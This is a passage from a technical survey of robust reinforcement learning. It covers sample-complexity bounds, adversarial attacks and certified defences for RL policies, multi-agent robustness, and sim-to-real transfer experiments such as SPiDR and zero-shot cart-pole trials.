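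Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and on Hopper, with 20 runs each. When they changed the force pushing the cart or the stiffness of Hopper's leg joints, RFQI's return fell more slowly than that of the ordinary algorithms. On CartPole it performed about as well as a soft-robust version of DQN, which needs data from several environments. Chen and colleagues include RFQI in RobustRLlib, so engineers can try it without writing their own version.

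### How much data robustness requires

The factor $1/\rho$ in RFQI's bound suggests that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. Shi and colleagues showed that this depends on the shape of the set. They studied tables with $S$ states and $A$ actions, sa-rectangular sets, and a simulator that can produce the same number of samples for every state and action. The method estimates the nominal probabilities from the samples and then applies robust backups. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case value, the number of samples it needs is proportional, apart from logarithms, to:

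| Problem | Samples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | $SA/\left((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\right)$ |
| Total variation, size $\sigma$ | $SA\,\min\{1/(1-\gamma),\,1/\sigma\}/\left((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2\right)$ |
| Chi-square, size $\sigma$ | at most $SA(1+\sigma)/\left((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\right)$ |

Under total variation, robust learning needs as many samples as ordinary learning when $\sigma$ is at most about $1-\gamma$, and fewer when $\sigma$ is larger. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, for example, it needs about a tenth as many. Shi and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no other method could do much better.

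The saving arises because a powerful adversary makes values more alike. It can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ at every step, so distant rewards matter less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, ordinary values can differ by up to 100, but robust values with $\sigma=0.1$ can differ by only about 9. An error of 1 is therefore a much looser standard in the robust problem. If the allowed error is instead the same fraction of each range, the formulas imply that robust learning needs about ten times as many samples as ordinary learning, so the saving matters only to an engineer who cares about error in units of reward.

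Chi-square uncertainty sets can require far more data than ordinary learning. At size $\sigma=1$, they require $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much, or 100 times as much for $\gamma=0.99$. For other sizes, the upper and lower bounds don't match, so the exact requirement is unknown.

To see why, suppose a fall has a probability of 0.01% in the nominal environment. A chi-square set of size 1 lets the adversary raise it to about 1%. But 1,000 samples will contain no fall about 90% of the time, and the estimated set then gives falls a probability of zero. Under total variation, the adversary can add its full share $\sigma$ to the worst state whether or not the samples contain a fall, so the exact probability matters much less.

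### Learning while acting

These results assume a simulator that can start from any state. A robot that learns by acting has to reach a state before it can learn about it, and the states that matter most in the worst case may be ones it rarely visits in the nominal environment. Ghosh and colleagues studied this online setting with general function classes. They assume that the adversary can't produce transitions that are impossible in the nominal environment, because otherwise the amount of data needed can grow exponentially.

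The RFL algorithm keeps every Q-function that fits the data so far almost as well as the best one. It acts on the most optimistic of these, records an episode, and discards the functions that no longer fit. Optimism makes the agent explore, because acting on a function that overestimates returns leads the agent to collect data that the function doesn't fit. As in RFQI, a second function class supplies the dual variables.

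The number of samples depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, not directly on the number of states. This dimension measures how many different situations the agent must experience before small errors there imply small errors elsewhere. For a table, it is at most about the number of state-action pairs, since each entry needs its own data. For linear functions in suitably linear problems, it is about the number of features.

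For total variation, the sample count is proportional to $H^5\min\{H,1/\sigma\}^2$ times this dimension times the logarithm of the size of the function classes, divided by $\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The comparable bound for ordinary learning has $H^3$. Both are upper bounds, so the extra factors may come from the proof.

The rate Ghosh and colleagues state for KL sets is doubtful. It is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so it falls to zero as the set shrinks to the nominal environment, even though the agent would still have to learn an ordinary task there. Their comparison also lists a lower bound for the tabular case that grows as the rarest transition becomes rarer, but their rate doesn't depend on that transition.

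*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends online robust learning with general function classes to several agents. According to the paper, earlier robust methods mostly depend on offline data with good coverage.

### The gap between the theorems and neural networks

Ghosh and colleagues tested a different algorithm from the one in their theorem because keeping every neural network that fits the data is impractical. Their program trains two Q-networks and a dual network on CartPole.

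| | In the theorem | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The most optimistic function that fits the data | Random actions, 5% of the time after the first 200 episodes |
| Fitting | The exact best fit in the class | One gradient update per environment step |
| Difficulty of the task | A known dimension, worked out for tables and linear functions | Unknown for the networks used |
| Size of the set | Fixed in advance | 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the type of test |

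The robust agent kept its return near the maximum of 500 when the pole was between a quarter and twice its normal length, while the best ordinary method scored between about 330 and 480. But the experiment had only three training runs, and Ghosh and colleagues used a different set size for random actions than for changes in force or pole length, so the tests may have influenced the choice. The networks also earned up to five times the return of a robust algorithm that uses a table, but the table probably lost information by dividing CartPole's continuous state into cells, which would make it a weak baseline.

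The bounds are also far too loose to certify a network. For two networks of the size Ghosh and colleagues used, each with about 17,400 weights stored as 32-bit numbers, the term $\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|)$ in RFQI's bound is about 770,000. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, limiting the bound's data term to 10, when the largest possible return is 100, takes about $3.6\times10^{21}$ transitions even with perfect coverage ($C=1$). Simulating that many at 100,000 steps a second would take more than a billion years. The training runs on CartPole used at most 250,000 steps.

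More data would not reduce the error term for backups that the function class can't represent exactly. With values of up to 100 and the same conditions as before, keeping this term below 10 requires a typical error of no more than about 0.0004 in representing a backup. Nobody can check this for a neural network, because the condition covers every function the network could represent. An engineer usually can't calculate $C$ either, because it involves every possible policy.

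The theorems' guarantees also cover different changes from those engineers usually worry about. A total-variation set of size 0.1 lets the adversary redirect a tenth of the probability separately at every state and action. A heavier payload, for example, instead changes nearly every transition slightly and in a related way. In a deterministic simulator, the payload moves each next state to a slightly different point, and the total-variation distance between the old and new transitions is 1, the maximum, however small the movement.

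The dual forms are still useful without the guarantee. Computing RFQI's targets requires a second network and one more fit per round, but no inner search for disturbances or extra environment steps. An engineer can tune the size of the uncertainty set on separate test conditions and compare the policy with one trained by domain randomisation on changes the machine is likely to encounter.

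## Images, certificates and many agents

Most of the learned adversaries described so far attacked simulated bodies, whose observations contain between 11 and 111 numbers. An Atari policy usually reads 28,224 pixel values, and a team of agents has many observations and actions that can be disturbed at once. At these sizes, a learned adversary may not find a harmful disturbance, and computed bounds can become too loose to prove anything.

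### An adversary for images

ATLA's adversary picks an error for every number in the observation. For an Atari game, it would need a network with 28,224 outputs and would have to learn by trial and error which combinations of errors harm the victim. Its first attempts would be close to random, and random errors within the usual limits hardly affect the victim's return, so the adversary would have almost no signal to learn from.

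PA-AD, the attack proposed in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, splits the job between two parts. The director learns by reinforcement learning how the victim's action probabilities should shift. The actor doesn't learn, but uses the gradient of the victim's network to compute pixel changes that cause the shift. Suppose a driving policy steers left with probability 0.7, straight on with 0.2 and right with 0.1. One step of the attack goes like this:

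1. The director sees the true state and picks a direction, such as "less left, more right".
2. The actor looks for the permitted image that moves the probabilities furthest in that direction, perhaps to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.
3. The victim acts on the changed image, and the director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

If the victim always takes the action it ranks highest, the director only has to choose an action for the victim to take, which in Pong means picking one of six. The director also learns from whole episodes, so it can steer the victim into a bad state over several steps. An attack that considers only the current step may miss such a sequence.

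The paper proves that the best director produces the strongest possible attack if the actor solves its problem exactly. The proof doesn't cover the experiments, because there the actor takes a single FGSM step. The table shows DQN's scores on four games, with both learned adversaries trained for five million frames.

| Game | Limit per pixel | No attack | Random noise | Adversary that picks every pixel | PA-AD |
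|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 0 |

The adversary that chose how to change every pixel did about as little harm as random noise. PA-AD's changes, and some that Huang and colleagues used, would disappear in an ordinary 8-bit image, so a real attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the camera's software had processed the image.

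PA-AD's advantage is smaller on simulated bodies. It reduced ordinary PPO's return on Hopper to 160, compared with 636 for the older adversary that picks every number, and on Ant to −2,580, compared with −872. On HalfCheetah, it was the weaker attack. PA-AD took 20% to 24% less time to train on the three tasks with complete timings, but its main benefit is that it finds harmful attacks more reliably. In tests of 216 combinations of settings for each attack on Walker2d, PA-AD brought the average return below 2,000 with about a fifth of them. The older adversary did so with only one, and most left the return above 4,000.

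PA-AD, the stronger attack, also lowers some earlier scores for robust policies. ATLA with memory and a penalty on action changes had kept a return of at least 3,765 on Ant under six types of attack, but PA-AD reduced that to 220. A policy trained against PA-AD kept 2,986. PA-AD needs the victim's weights, so it is more useful to engineers testing or training their own policies than to outsiders.

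### Why bounds loosen with depth

Interval bound propagation needs no adversary, but its ranges can get looser with each layer. Take two inputs, 1.0 and 0.5, each with an error of at most 0.1. The first layer computes their sum and difference. The second layer computes half the sum and half the difference of those two results, which gives back the original inputs. The true error after two layers is therefore still at most 0.1. (All the values are positive, so the usual maximum with zero would not change them.)

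IBP correctly puts the sum between 1.3 and 1.7 and the difference between 0.3 and 0.7. But in the second layer it treats the two ranges as independent, so it calculates an error of (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. In fact, the sum reaches 1.7 only when both inputs are at their highest, which makes the difference 0.5.

Each further pair of layers doubles the calculated error again if we leave out the maximum with zero:

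| Layers | True error | Error according to IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

Wide layers can make the problem worse. If each layer has 512 neurons, and each neuron adds and subtracts all 512 values in a different pattern, two layers could return their inputs unchanged while IBP widened the ranges 512-fold.

This example is extreme, because real networks don't undo their own calculations like this. Training on the bounds also favours weights that keep the ranges narrow. But this restricts what the network can compute, which may be one reason RADIAL-PPO had such a low undisturbed return on Walker2d.

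### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees without analysing the network's internals. It adds Gaussian noise to the observation and averages the network's outputs over that noise. If two observations differ by much less than the standard deviation of the noise, their noisy versions have almost the same distribution, so their average outputs must be almost the same too, however deep the network is. The difference is usually measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

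Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied this to Q-functions. At each state, their method averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. If the averages for the best and second-best actions are $q_1$ and $q_2$, on a scale from 0 to 1, no change with an L2 norm below

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

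can alter the action. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$, $q_1=0.7$ and $q_2=0.5$, the certified radius $r$ is 0.026. More noise makes the averages smoother but also brings them closer together, so the radius is largest at some intermediate level.

Certificates for individual steps bound the return by themselves only if they cover every action in the episode. The attack then changes nothing, and the return stays the same. But if the certificate fails at just one of 1,000 steps, the attack may change that action and take the agent into states that nobody has certified. In principle, a program could follow every sequence of actions the attack might cause, but two possible actions at each of 20 steps already give about a million sequences.

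Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly. Their agent adds fresh noise to each observation, and the certificate holds even if some of its actions change. A budget $B$ limits the L2 norm of all the adversary's changes in an episode taken together, so the adversary can make larger changes at critical moments.

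The proof is harder than for a single image because the adversary can see the effects of earlier noise and adapt to them. Kumar and colleagues showed that even so, the worst case is no worse than if the adversary spent its whole budget on one number in the first observation. If the noisy policy reaches a given return with probability $p$ when there is no attack, then under attack it does so with probability at least

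$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

For example, a policy that wins 95% of its games with noise of 0.2 is guaranteed to win at least 74% against an adversary with a budget of 0.2, but only 36% against one with a budget of 0.4. On Pong and Cartpole, the guaranteed average for the smoothed policy was higher than the average that undefended policies achieved under attack.

The two methods need their samples at different times. CROP has to average over many noisy observations before every decision. Wu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to account for sampling error. By that inequality, showing with 99% confidence for each average that the best action is ahead of the next best takes roughly 230 network evaluations if the gap between them is 0.2, 3,700 if it is 0.05, and 92,000 if it is 0.01. A graphics processor can run these evaluations in parallel, but a small on-board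 computer making 50 decisions a second may not keep up.

Policy smoothing needs only one noise sample per decision and adds almost no computation in use, but the engineer must first run many full episodes to estimate $p$. At 95% confidence, 100 episodes leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points across the whole distribution of returns, and 10,000 episodes reduce it to 1.4. On a real machine, 10,000 episodes of 20 seconds each would take 56 hours. A simulator can run them quickly, but the certificate then applies only to the simulated dynamics. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) reports higher guaranteed returns with less computation and also covers other norms.

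The more serious limitation is that these certificates cover much weaker attacks than the limit used in most Atari experiments, which lets each pixel change by one brightness level. Changing every pixel of one 84-by-84 image by one level has an L2 norm of 84/255, or 0.33. Doing so in 100 images gives a total norm of 3.3, which is 33 times a noise level of 0.1, and the guaranteed return is then practically zero. Raising the noise enough to cover such an attack would obscure the images.

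### Training for a larger certificate

Engineers can train a policy for smoothing by adding noise to its observations, but this doesn't directly increase the certified radius. For a whole episode, that radius is the largest budget at which the expected return stays above a chosen level. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train policies to maximise this radius. Their method, CAMP (certified-radius-maximising policy), works with DQN and discrete actions.

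The exact radius comes from a numerical search, so it has no gradient to train on. Wang and colleagues replace it with a radius for each step, which grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values. For a noisy observation $\tilde s$ with best action $a_1$ and runner-up $a_2$, the loss is

$$\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ \eta-\left[Q(\tilde s,a_1)-Q(\tilde s,a_2)\right]\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the desired gap and $\lambda$ the weight of the loss. A reference network serves as a check on whether $a_1$ really is the better action.

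Widening the gap between a network's two best actions can distort its values, as the penalty in SA-DDQN can. Wang and colleagues found that adding the gap-widening loss to ordinary Q-learning led to overestimated values, so they train two networks. The reference network learns Q-values from rewards in the usual way, while the primary network imitates the reference network's action preferences and widens the gap between its own two best actions. The widened gap never enters the training targets, so the error can't build up from state to state.

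For Atari games, the method amounts to distillation. Wang and colleagues train the reference network for 10 million steps, freeze it, and then train a copy for another million steps with the imitation and gap losses. The table compares the training time with that of training on noisy observations alone, in GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 cards.

| Task | Noisy observations | CAMP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
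| Cartpole, one frame | 0.47 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| Cartpole, five frames | 0.42 | 0.93 | 2.2 |
| Highway driving | 7.00 | 13.78 | 2.0 |
| Pong, one round | 12.73 | 27.91 | 2.2 |
| Freeway | 14.60 | 29.75 | 2.0 |
| BankHeist | 19.63 | 20.11 | 1.02 |

Surprisingly, a second stage with a tenth of the steps doubled the time on Pong and Freeway. The times include validation, which may explain much of the increase. On these two games, Wang and colleagues tested the primary network every 1,000 steps and the reference network every 100,000, with 100 episodes per test, so the primary network needed 100,000 test episodes and the reference network 10,000. Validating less often might greatly reduce the total time.

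Certification requires computation beyond training. Wang and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each certificate. On Cartpole, that is up to two million steps, four times as many as training took.

CAMP's largest improvement was on Cartpole with five frames and noise of 0.4, where it doubled the guaranteed return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also did clearly better in the driving task. The gains on Atari games were smaller and most noticeable at budgets of 0.04 to 0.25 on Pong, 0.15 to 0.40 on Freeway and up to 0.30 on BankHeist. Most of these budgets are smaller than the 0.33 needed to change every pixel of one image by one level.

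Wang and colleagues suggest that Atari policies are naturally more robust to attack, but the policies may have seemed robust because the total attack budget was small. The largest total budget in their Atari attacks was 0.35. PA-AD's changes of 0.0002 per pixel, which made the agent lose every point in Pong, would add up to about 1.1 over 1,000 decisions.

Even on Cartpole, policies trained with CAMP did not clearly prefer one action in every state. Over 10,000 games per policy, the smallest gap between the two best actions was zero for training with noise alone and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. A policy that switches between two actions must come close to a tie somewhere, so a certificate that covers every state probably cannot be achieved on such tasks.

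### Teams of agents

With several agents, an adversary must also choose which ones to disturb. If it disturbs at least one agent and at most half the team, there are 162 possible choices for a team of eight, 637 for a team of ten and about 614 million for a team of 30. If each disturbed agent has ten possible actions, a group of four also has 10,000 joint actions. No training run can cover every combination for a large team, so methods have to sample them or search for the most harmful ones.

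*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents IBAL, a method that randomly splits the team into two groups at the start of each episode. It hides the groups from each other by setting parts of their observations to zero. At random steps, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with ones that have as little connection as possible to what the other group is doing.

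The program measures these connections by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent observed 80 numbers and the attack hid 35 of them, finding the best set to hide would mean comparing about $6\times10^{22}$ combinations for that agent alone. IBAL instead scores each number separately for each teammate, adds up the scores for the current grouping and hides the numbers with the highest totals. This ignores information that several numbers share. Lee and colleagues found the error negligible, but checked it only on two of their smallest tasks.

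They tested IBAL on battles in the video game StarCraft II, where a team of units must defeat an enemy team. The base learner was QMIX, which learns a Q-function for each agent and combines them into a value for the whole team. ROMANCE trains against attackers that push agents towards low-value actions at critical moments. WALL trains against an attack that targets one agent after another, and ERNIE uses a penalty instead of an adversary. The table shows the time for 10 million steps on the smallest and largest of four timed maps, and the average time over all four. It also shows the win rate on the largest map when one unit is disabled.

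| Method | 3 agents | 10 agents | Average | Relative to QMIX | Wins with one unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 36 h 34 min | 57 h 34 min | 47 h 19 min | 1.00 | 51% |
| ERNIE | 41 h 30 min | 58 h 10 min | 50 h 58 min | 1.08 | 70% |
| FGSM | 46 h 55 min | 63 h 35 min | 54 h 32 min | 1.15 | 67% |
| IBAL | 48 h 12 min | 65 h 40 min | 55 h 42 min | 1.18 | 93% |
| ROMANCE | 53 h 48 min | 130 h 10 min | 100 h 4 min | 2.11 | 72% |
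| WALL | 90 h 3 min | 110 h 42 min | 100 h 19 min | 2.12 | 77% |
| ATLA | 100 h 52 min | 99 h 4 min | 106 h 14 min | 2.25 | 66% |

IBAL took about 18% longer than QMIX. ATLA took 91% longer than IBAL, and ROMANCE and WALL each took 80% longer, so all three took more than twice as long as QMIX. Lee and colleagues attribute the extra time to the trained adversaries in ATLA and ROMANCE and to a transformer network in WALL.

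Going from three to ten agents increased QMIX's time by 57% and IBAL's by 36%, while ROMANCE's more than doubled and ATLA's hardly changed. These times grow far more slowly than the number of possible groups, but they don't measure how many of those groups the policy has trained with. If episodes last 100 steps and IBAL draws groups of up to five from a team of ten, it draws each group of five about 66 times during training. With a team of 30, it would never draw most of the larger groups.

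IBAL's high win rate with a disabled unit is partly expected, since its training hides teammates from each other. WALL and IBAL each did better against the attack they had trained on. On the ten-agent map, WALL won 96% of games against its own attack and 14% against IBAL's, while IBAL won 89% against its own attack and 84% against WALL's. IBAL's robustness therefore carried over better to an attack it had not trained on, though with seven methods and mostly mild attacks this is limited evidence.

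Extra agents alone do not make a team robust. In a simpler food-gathering task with 15 agents, QMIX succeeded in 96% of episodes without an attack. Under IBAL's attack, its success rate fell to 54%, little better than the 48% with five agents. IBAL's success rate under the same attack rose from 70% with five agents to 96% with 15, so extra agents helped when the team had learned to work without some of its members.

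### Do larger networks or more data help?

There are few direct measurements of the effect of network size. Wang and colleagues used one network design per type of task, and Lee and colleagues varied the number of agents but did not report results for different network sizes. The clearest comparison is still by Zhao and colleagues (2019), who found that small networks often did better. However, they used ordinary PPO and networks of at most a few thousand weights, so their results provide little evidence about networks with millions of weights or about robust training.

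The evidence on data is also indirect. The closest 2026 result to a scaling curve is Kim and Sreenath's test of RAPO on Ant, where the gains stopped at 16 simulators. The test varied the training conditions but not the task, so it doesn't show how a larger network would use the extra variety.

A proper scaling test would also have to tune the attack separately for each network size. Repeating the search over 216 PA-AD settings for one Walker2d policy would take about 315 GPU-hours at the measured speed. With five network sizes and five training runs for each, the attacks alone would take about 7,900 GPU-hours, which may be one reason such measurements are rare.

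## Taking robust policies into real use

A simulator usually gives the policy an exact, current observation, pauses until the policy has picked an action, and then carries it out immediately. A real machine keeps moving while its computer works, and a bad action can break it. Engineers must therefore handle delays, missing measurements and safety limits that most of the earlier experiments left out.

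### What changes outside the simulator

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues studied the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning and built a suite of test tasks based on them. The suite includes delays and combinations of disturbances, but according to Chen and colleagues, none of the algorithms evaluated on it were robust ones. Their library, RobustRLlib, tests robust methods under some of the same conditions.

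With a delay of $k$ steps, $k$ earlier commands are still on their way to the motors when the policy picks the next one. The observation alone doesn't show what state the robot will be in when the new command arrives. The policy can learn to predict this if the engineer adds those $k$ commands to its input. In RobustRLlib, the Unitree G1 humanoid robot takes 37 motor commands 50 times a second, so a delay of 80 milliseconds lasts four steps and adds 148 numbers to the input. If the delay varies, the policy also has to infer how old its information is.

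A simulator can also provide quantities that a real robot has no sensor for, such as the friction under each foot. The engineer can use these during training to improve the value estimates, but the policy should receive only what the real robot's sensors can measure.

A deployed policy must make each decision within a fixed time. At 50 decisions a second, reading the sensors, running the network and sending the command must together take less than 20 milliseconds. If they take 25 milliseconds, some commands arrive a step late. On small computers, this limit rules out some defences, such as randomised smoothing with thousands of network evaluations per decision.

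Finally, real trials are slow. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer needs 299 trials in a row without a failure, which takes about ten hours at two minutes per trial. Comparing two policies takes more trials. If one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 90%, about 200 trials of each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

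### Safety limits and SPiDR

A high return can hide damage, for example if a robot arm opens a drawer quickly by forcing its joints against their stops. An engineer can treat such damage separately by assigning a cost to every step and limiting the total. If $C(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$ and $d$ the budget, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d$$

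Domain randomisation can be combined with this limit, but domain randomisation averages the cost over the simulated environments. Suppose a policy has costs of 10, 10, 10 and 40 in four equally likely simulators. The average is 17.5, which meets a budget of 20, but the policy would incur twice the budget on a real machine that resembles the fourth simulator.

A correction for this comes from As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*. The name stands for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation". They proved that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term for the simulators' errors:

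$$C_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^*)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ denotes the simulator's parameters, $\hat p_\xi$ its dynamics and $p^*$ the real dynamics. $L_C$ measures how quickly future cost changes between neighbouring states. The Wasserstein distance $D_W$ measures how far the simulated next states must move to match the real ones. If a payload shifts every next state by 0.01, this distance is only 0.01, whereas total variation can be large even for a small shift. With $\gamma=0.99$, the distance is multiplied by $99L_C$, so even small errors can matter.

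An engineer knows neither $L_C$ nor the real dynamics before deployment. SPiDR therefore uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute. It starts $n$ simulators with different parameters from the same state, gives them the same action, and adds up the variances of the numbers in their next states:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how pessimistic the method is. Suppose four simulators with different floor friction predict torso angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 radians after a fast step. The variance is 0.035, so with $\lambda=10$ the step receives an extra penalty of 0.35. A slower step that leads to the same angle in all four simulators receives no extra penalty, so this term favours the slower step.

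Training changes only how the program collects data:

1. Draw a batch of simulators, as in domain randomisation, and run the policy in each.
2. At every step, compute the next state in the additional simulators too, and use these results only for the variance.
3. Store the trajectory with the increased cost.
4. Update the policy with any algorithm that can handle a cost limit.

In an example with a four-legged robot, the disagreement rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over. A policy that avoids these events also avoids the situations where the simulator is least reliable.

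If the penalty is at least as large as the error term for every state and action, any solution of the penalised problem stays within the real budget. But the penalty is zero when all the simulators predict the same wrong movement, which may happen if they all omit the same loose cable. The variance is also a squared distance, so the penalty falls to a quarter when the disagreement halves, although the simulators' error may only have halved. A $\lambda$ that is high enough for large disagreements may therefore be too low for small ones.

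The guarantee covers the average cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the budget. It also gives no lower bound on performance. The policy may avoid actions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. If the penalty is too large, there may be no policy that stays within the budget.

SPiDR has also run on two real robotic platforms, where As and colleagues report that it kept to the safety limits without any training on the machines and matched or exceeded the task performance of ordinary domain randomisation. They found that ordinary randomisation could break the limits. This supports adding some pessimism to randomisation, but SPiDR doesn't train against an adversary, so the result provides little evidence about methods such as RARL.

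### A humanoid, a drawer and a camera-guided robot

Chen and colleagues ran three tests on advanced robots in RobustRLlib, all in simulation, and included SPiDR in the first two. The tests on the G1 and a Franka robot arm used Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs many robots at once on a graphics processor. They compared five methods with PPO as the base learner: ordinary PPO, PPO with domain randomisation, ATLA, SPiDR, and RAMU, which makes the targets for both reward and cost more pessimistic. Each method had three training runs and 128 test episodes per condition.

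For the G1, the performance score was the average return over five conditions outside the training ranges, including a very slippery floor, links 50% heavier than normal and a command delay of 80 milliseconds. The safety score was the share of episodes in which the robot lasted 20 seconds with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. Under the two policies with the highest performance scores, the robot lasted that long in only about a quarter of these episodes. Only one of the five performance conditions was a longer delay, so a policy could score well even if it handled late commands badly. SPiDR had the highest return and survival rate under delay.

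It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the learning rule, because a policy trained without delays is at a clear disadvantage in this test. Ordinary PPO and RAMU were trained without randomisation, while the training ranges given for the other methods include delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds. However, the separate settings for randomised PPO on the G1 list sensor noise and pushes but no delay.

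The arm had to open a drawer by more than 30 centimetres in 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as a slippery handle or a delay of 50 milliseconds. Randomised PPO and SPiDR both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR stayed within the budget for joint-limit costs in 84% of episodes and randomised PPO never did.

Randomised PPO had no cost limit in training, so nothing discouraged it from pushing the joints to their stops. SPiDR has both a limit and a penalty for disagreement between simulators, so training randomised PPO with the same limit but without the penalty would show how much the penalty contributes. SPiDR still exceeded the budget in 16% of episodes, which is too many if exceeding it would damage a gearbox.

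The training budgets were also less equal than they appear. Each method had about 157 million environment steps on the drawer task. ATLA used half of these to train its adversary, so its policy trained on half as much data. SPiDR ran eight additional simulators per environment, which added about 1.26 billion simulated steps that did not count towards the total. This may be acceptable with a fast parallel simulator, but it would add a lot of training time with a slow one.

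The third test used $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model, which is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues trained it further on demonstrations of two robot arms putting a battery into a computer mouse, then varied eight conditions one at a time. At the largest changes tested, the model kept 95% of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 33% under image blur.

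How much a disturbance altered the images did not predict how much it harmed performance. Blur altered them by only 13% but did more harm than a change in brightness, which altered them about seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance. Blur removes the edges that the model may need to locate the battery, while a brighter picture can keep them.

The score measures how closely the arms' joints followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery went in. A model that found another way to insert the battery would lose points. The score may also understate the harm from gravity if the simulated motors hold the commanded joint positions while the battery slips. On the real platform, Chen and colleagues measured command noise of 0.020 radians and a delay of 83 milliseconds, or five steps at 60 commands a second. They used these values for the second of four test levels, so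 the strongest tests went well beyond the measured conditions.

### Trials on a real cart and pole

A small machine can reveal problems that a large simulated test misses. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained one policy to swing up a pole hanging from a motorised cart and another to keep it upright. They then used both policies on the machine "zero-shot", meaning without any further training there.

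The balancing policy worked straight away, although it had trained in a single simulated environment without randomisation. In five recorded trials, it recovered after the experimenters tapped the pole, tilting it by up to about 14 degrees. With no failures in five trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

The first swing-up policy also worked in simulation, but in the trial it broke a plastic wheel on the cart in less than two seconds. It had learned to switch the motor between nearly full power in opposite directions. At one point, the voltage went from −6.5 to 9.1 in 0.02 seconds, the cart slipped, and the wheel broke. Nothing in the simulation had penalised this behaviour. When Xu and Tran added moderate noise to the simulation, the same violent switching appeared, so a simple test could have revealed the problem before the trial.

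They then put a low-pass filter between the policy and the motor, both in training and on the machine:

$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\frac{h}{\tau}(x_t-y_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the voltage that the policy requests, $y_t$ the voltage that the motor receives, $h$ the time step of 0.01 seconds and $\tau$ a constant of 0.3 seconds. Each step closes one thirtieth of the gap between the two voltages. Even if the policy switches from −10 to 10 volts, the motor voltage rises by only 0.67 volts in the next step, or 67 volts per second, compared with more than 750 before. However, the motor voltage also responds more slowly, taking about 0.3 seconds to cover 63% of a change.

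Xu and Tran also randomised the physical parameters, and in most runs they widened the ranges gradually at the start of training. The table shows how many of 100 simulated episodes brought the pole close to upright within seven seconds, followed by the result on the real cart.

| Randomised parameters | Moderate simulated noise | Severe simulated noise | Real cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two runs) | 100 and 100 | 83 and 82 | Failed |
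| All physical parameters, by up to 10% | 100 | 88 | Failed |
| Three motor parameters, by up to 5% | 100 | 100 | Worked |
| Those three and hinge damping, by up to 10% | 100 | 88 | Failed |

The policies trained without randomisation succeeded in more than 80% of the severe simulated tests but never brought the real pole close to upright. The simulated tests mainly added noise to the observations and commands. According to the published settings, they varied the physical parameters by at most 0.1%, so they revealed little about how the policies would handle errors in the model.

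The one policy that worked had the narrowest randomisation. Xu and Tran used a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strongly each parameter affects the motion, to pick three parameters with low to moderate effects. Their results suggest that wide randomisation can do harm when the simulator is already close to the real machine. However, the successful policy differed from the others in the number of parameters randomised, the width of the ranges and, in some cases, how quickly the ranges widened. Chance could also explain why only one policy worked, because the training runs were not repeated. Xu and Tran describe the evidence as coming from a limited campaign.

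The trials also didn't include a policy trained against an adversary, so they don't show whether worst-case training would have beaten randomisation. But they show that using a filter and choosing the right parameters to randomise can matter more than randomising more of them.

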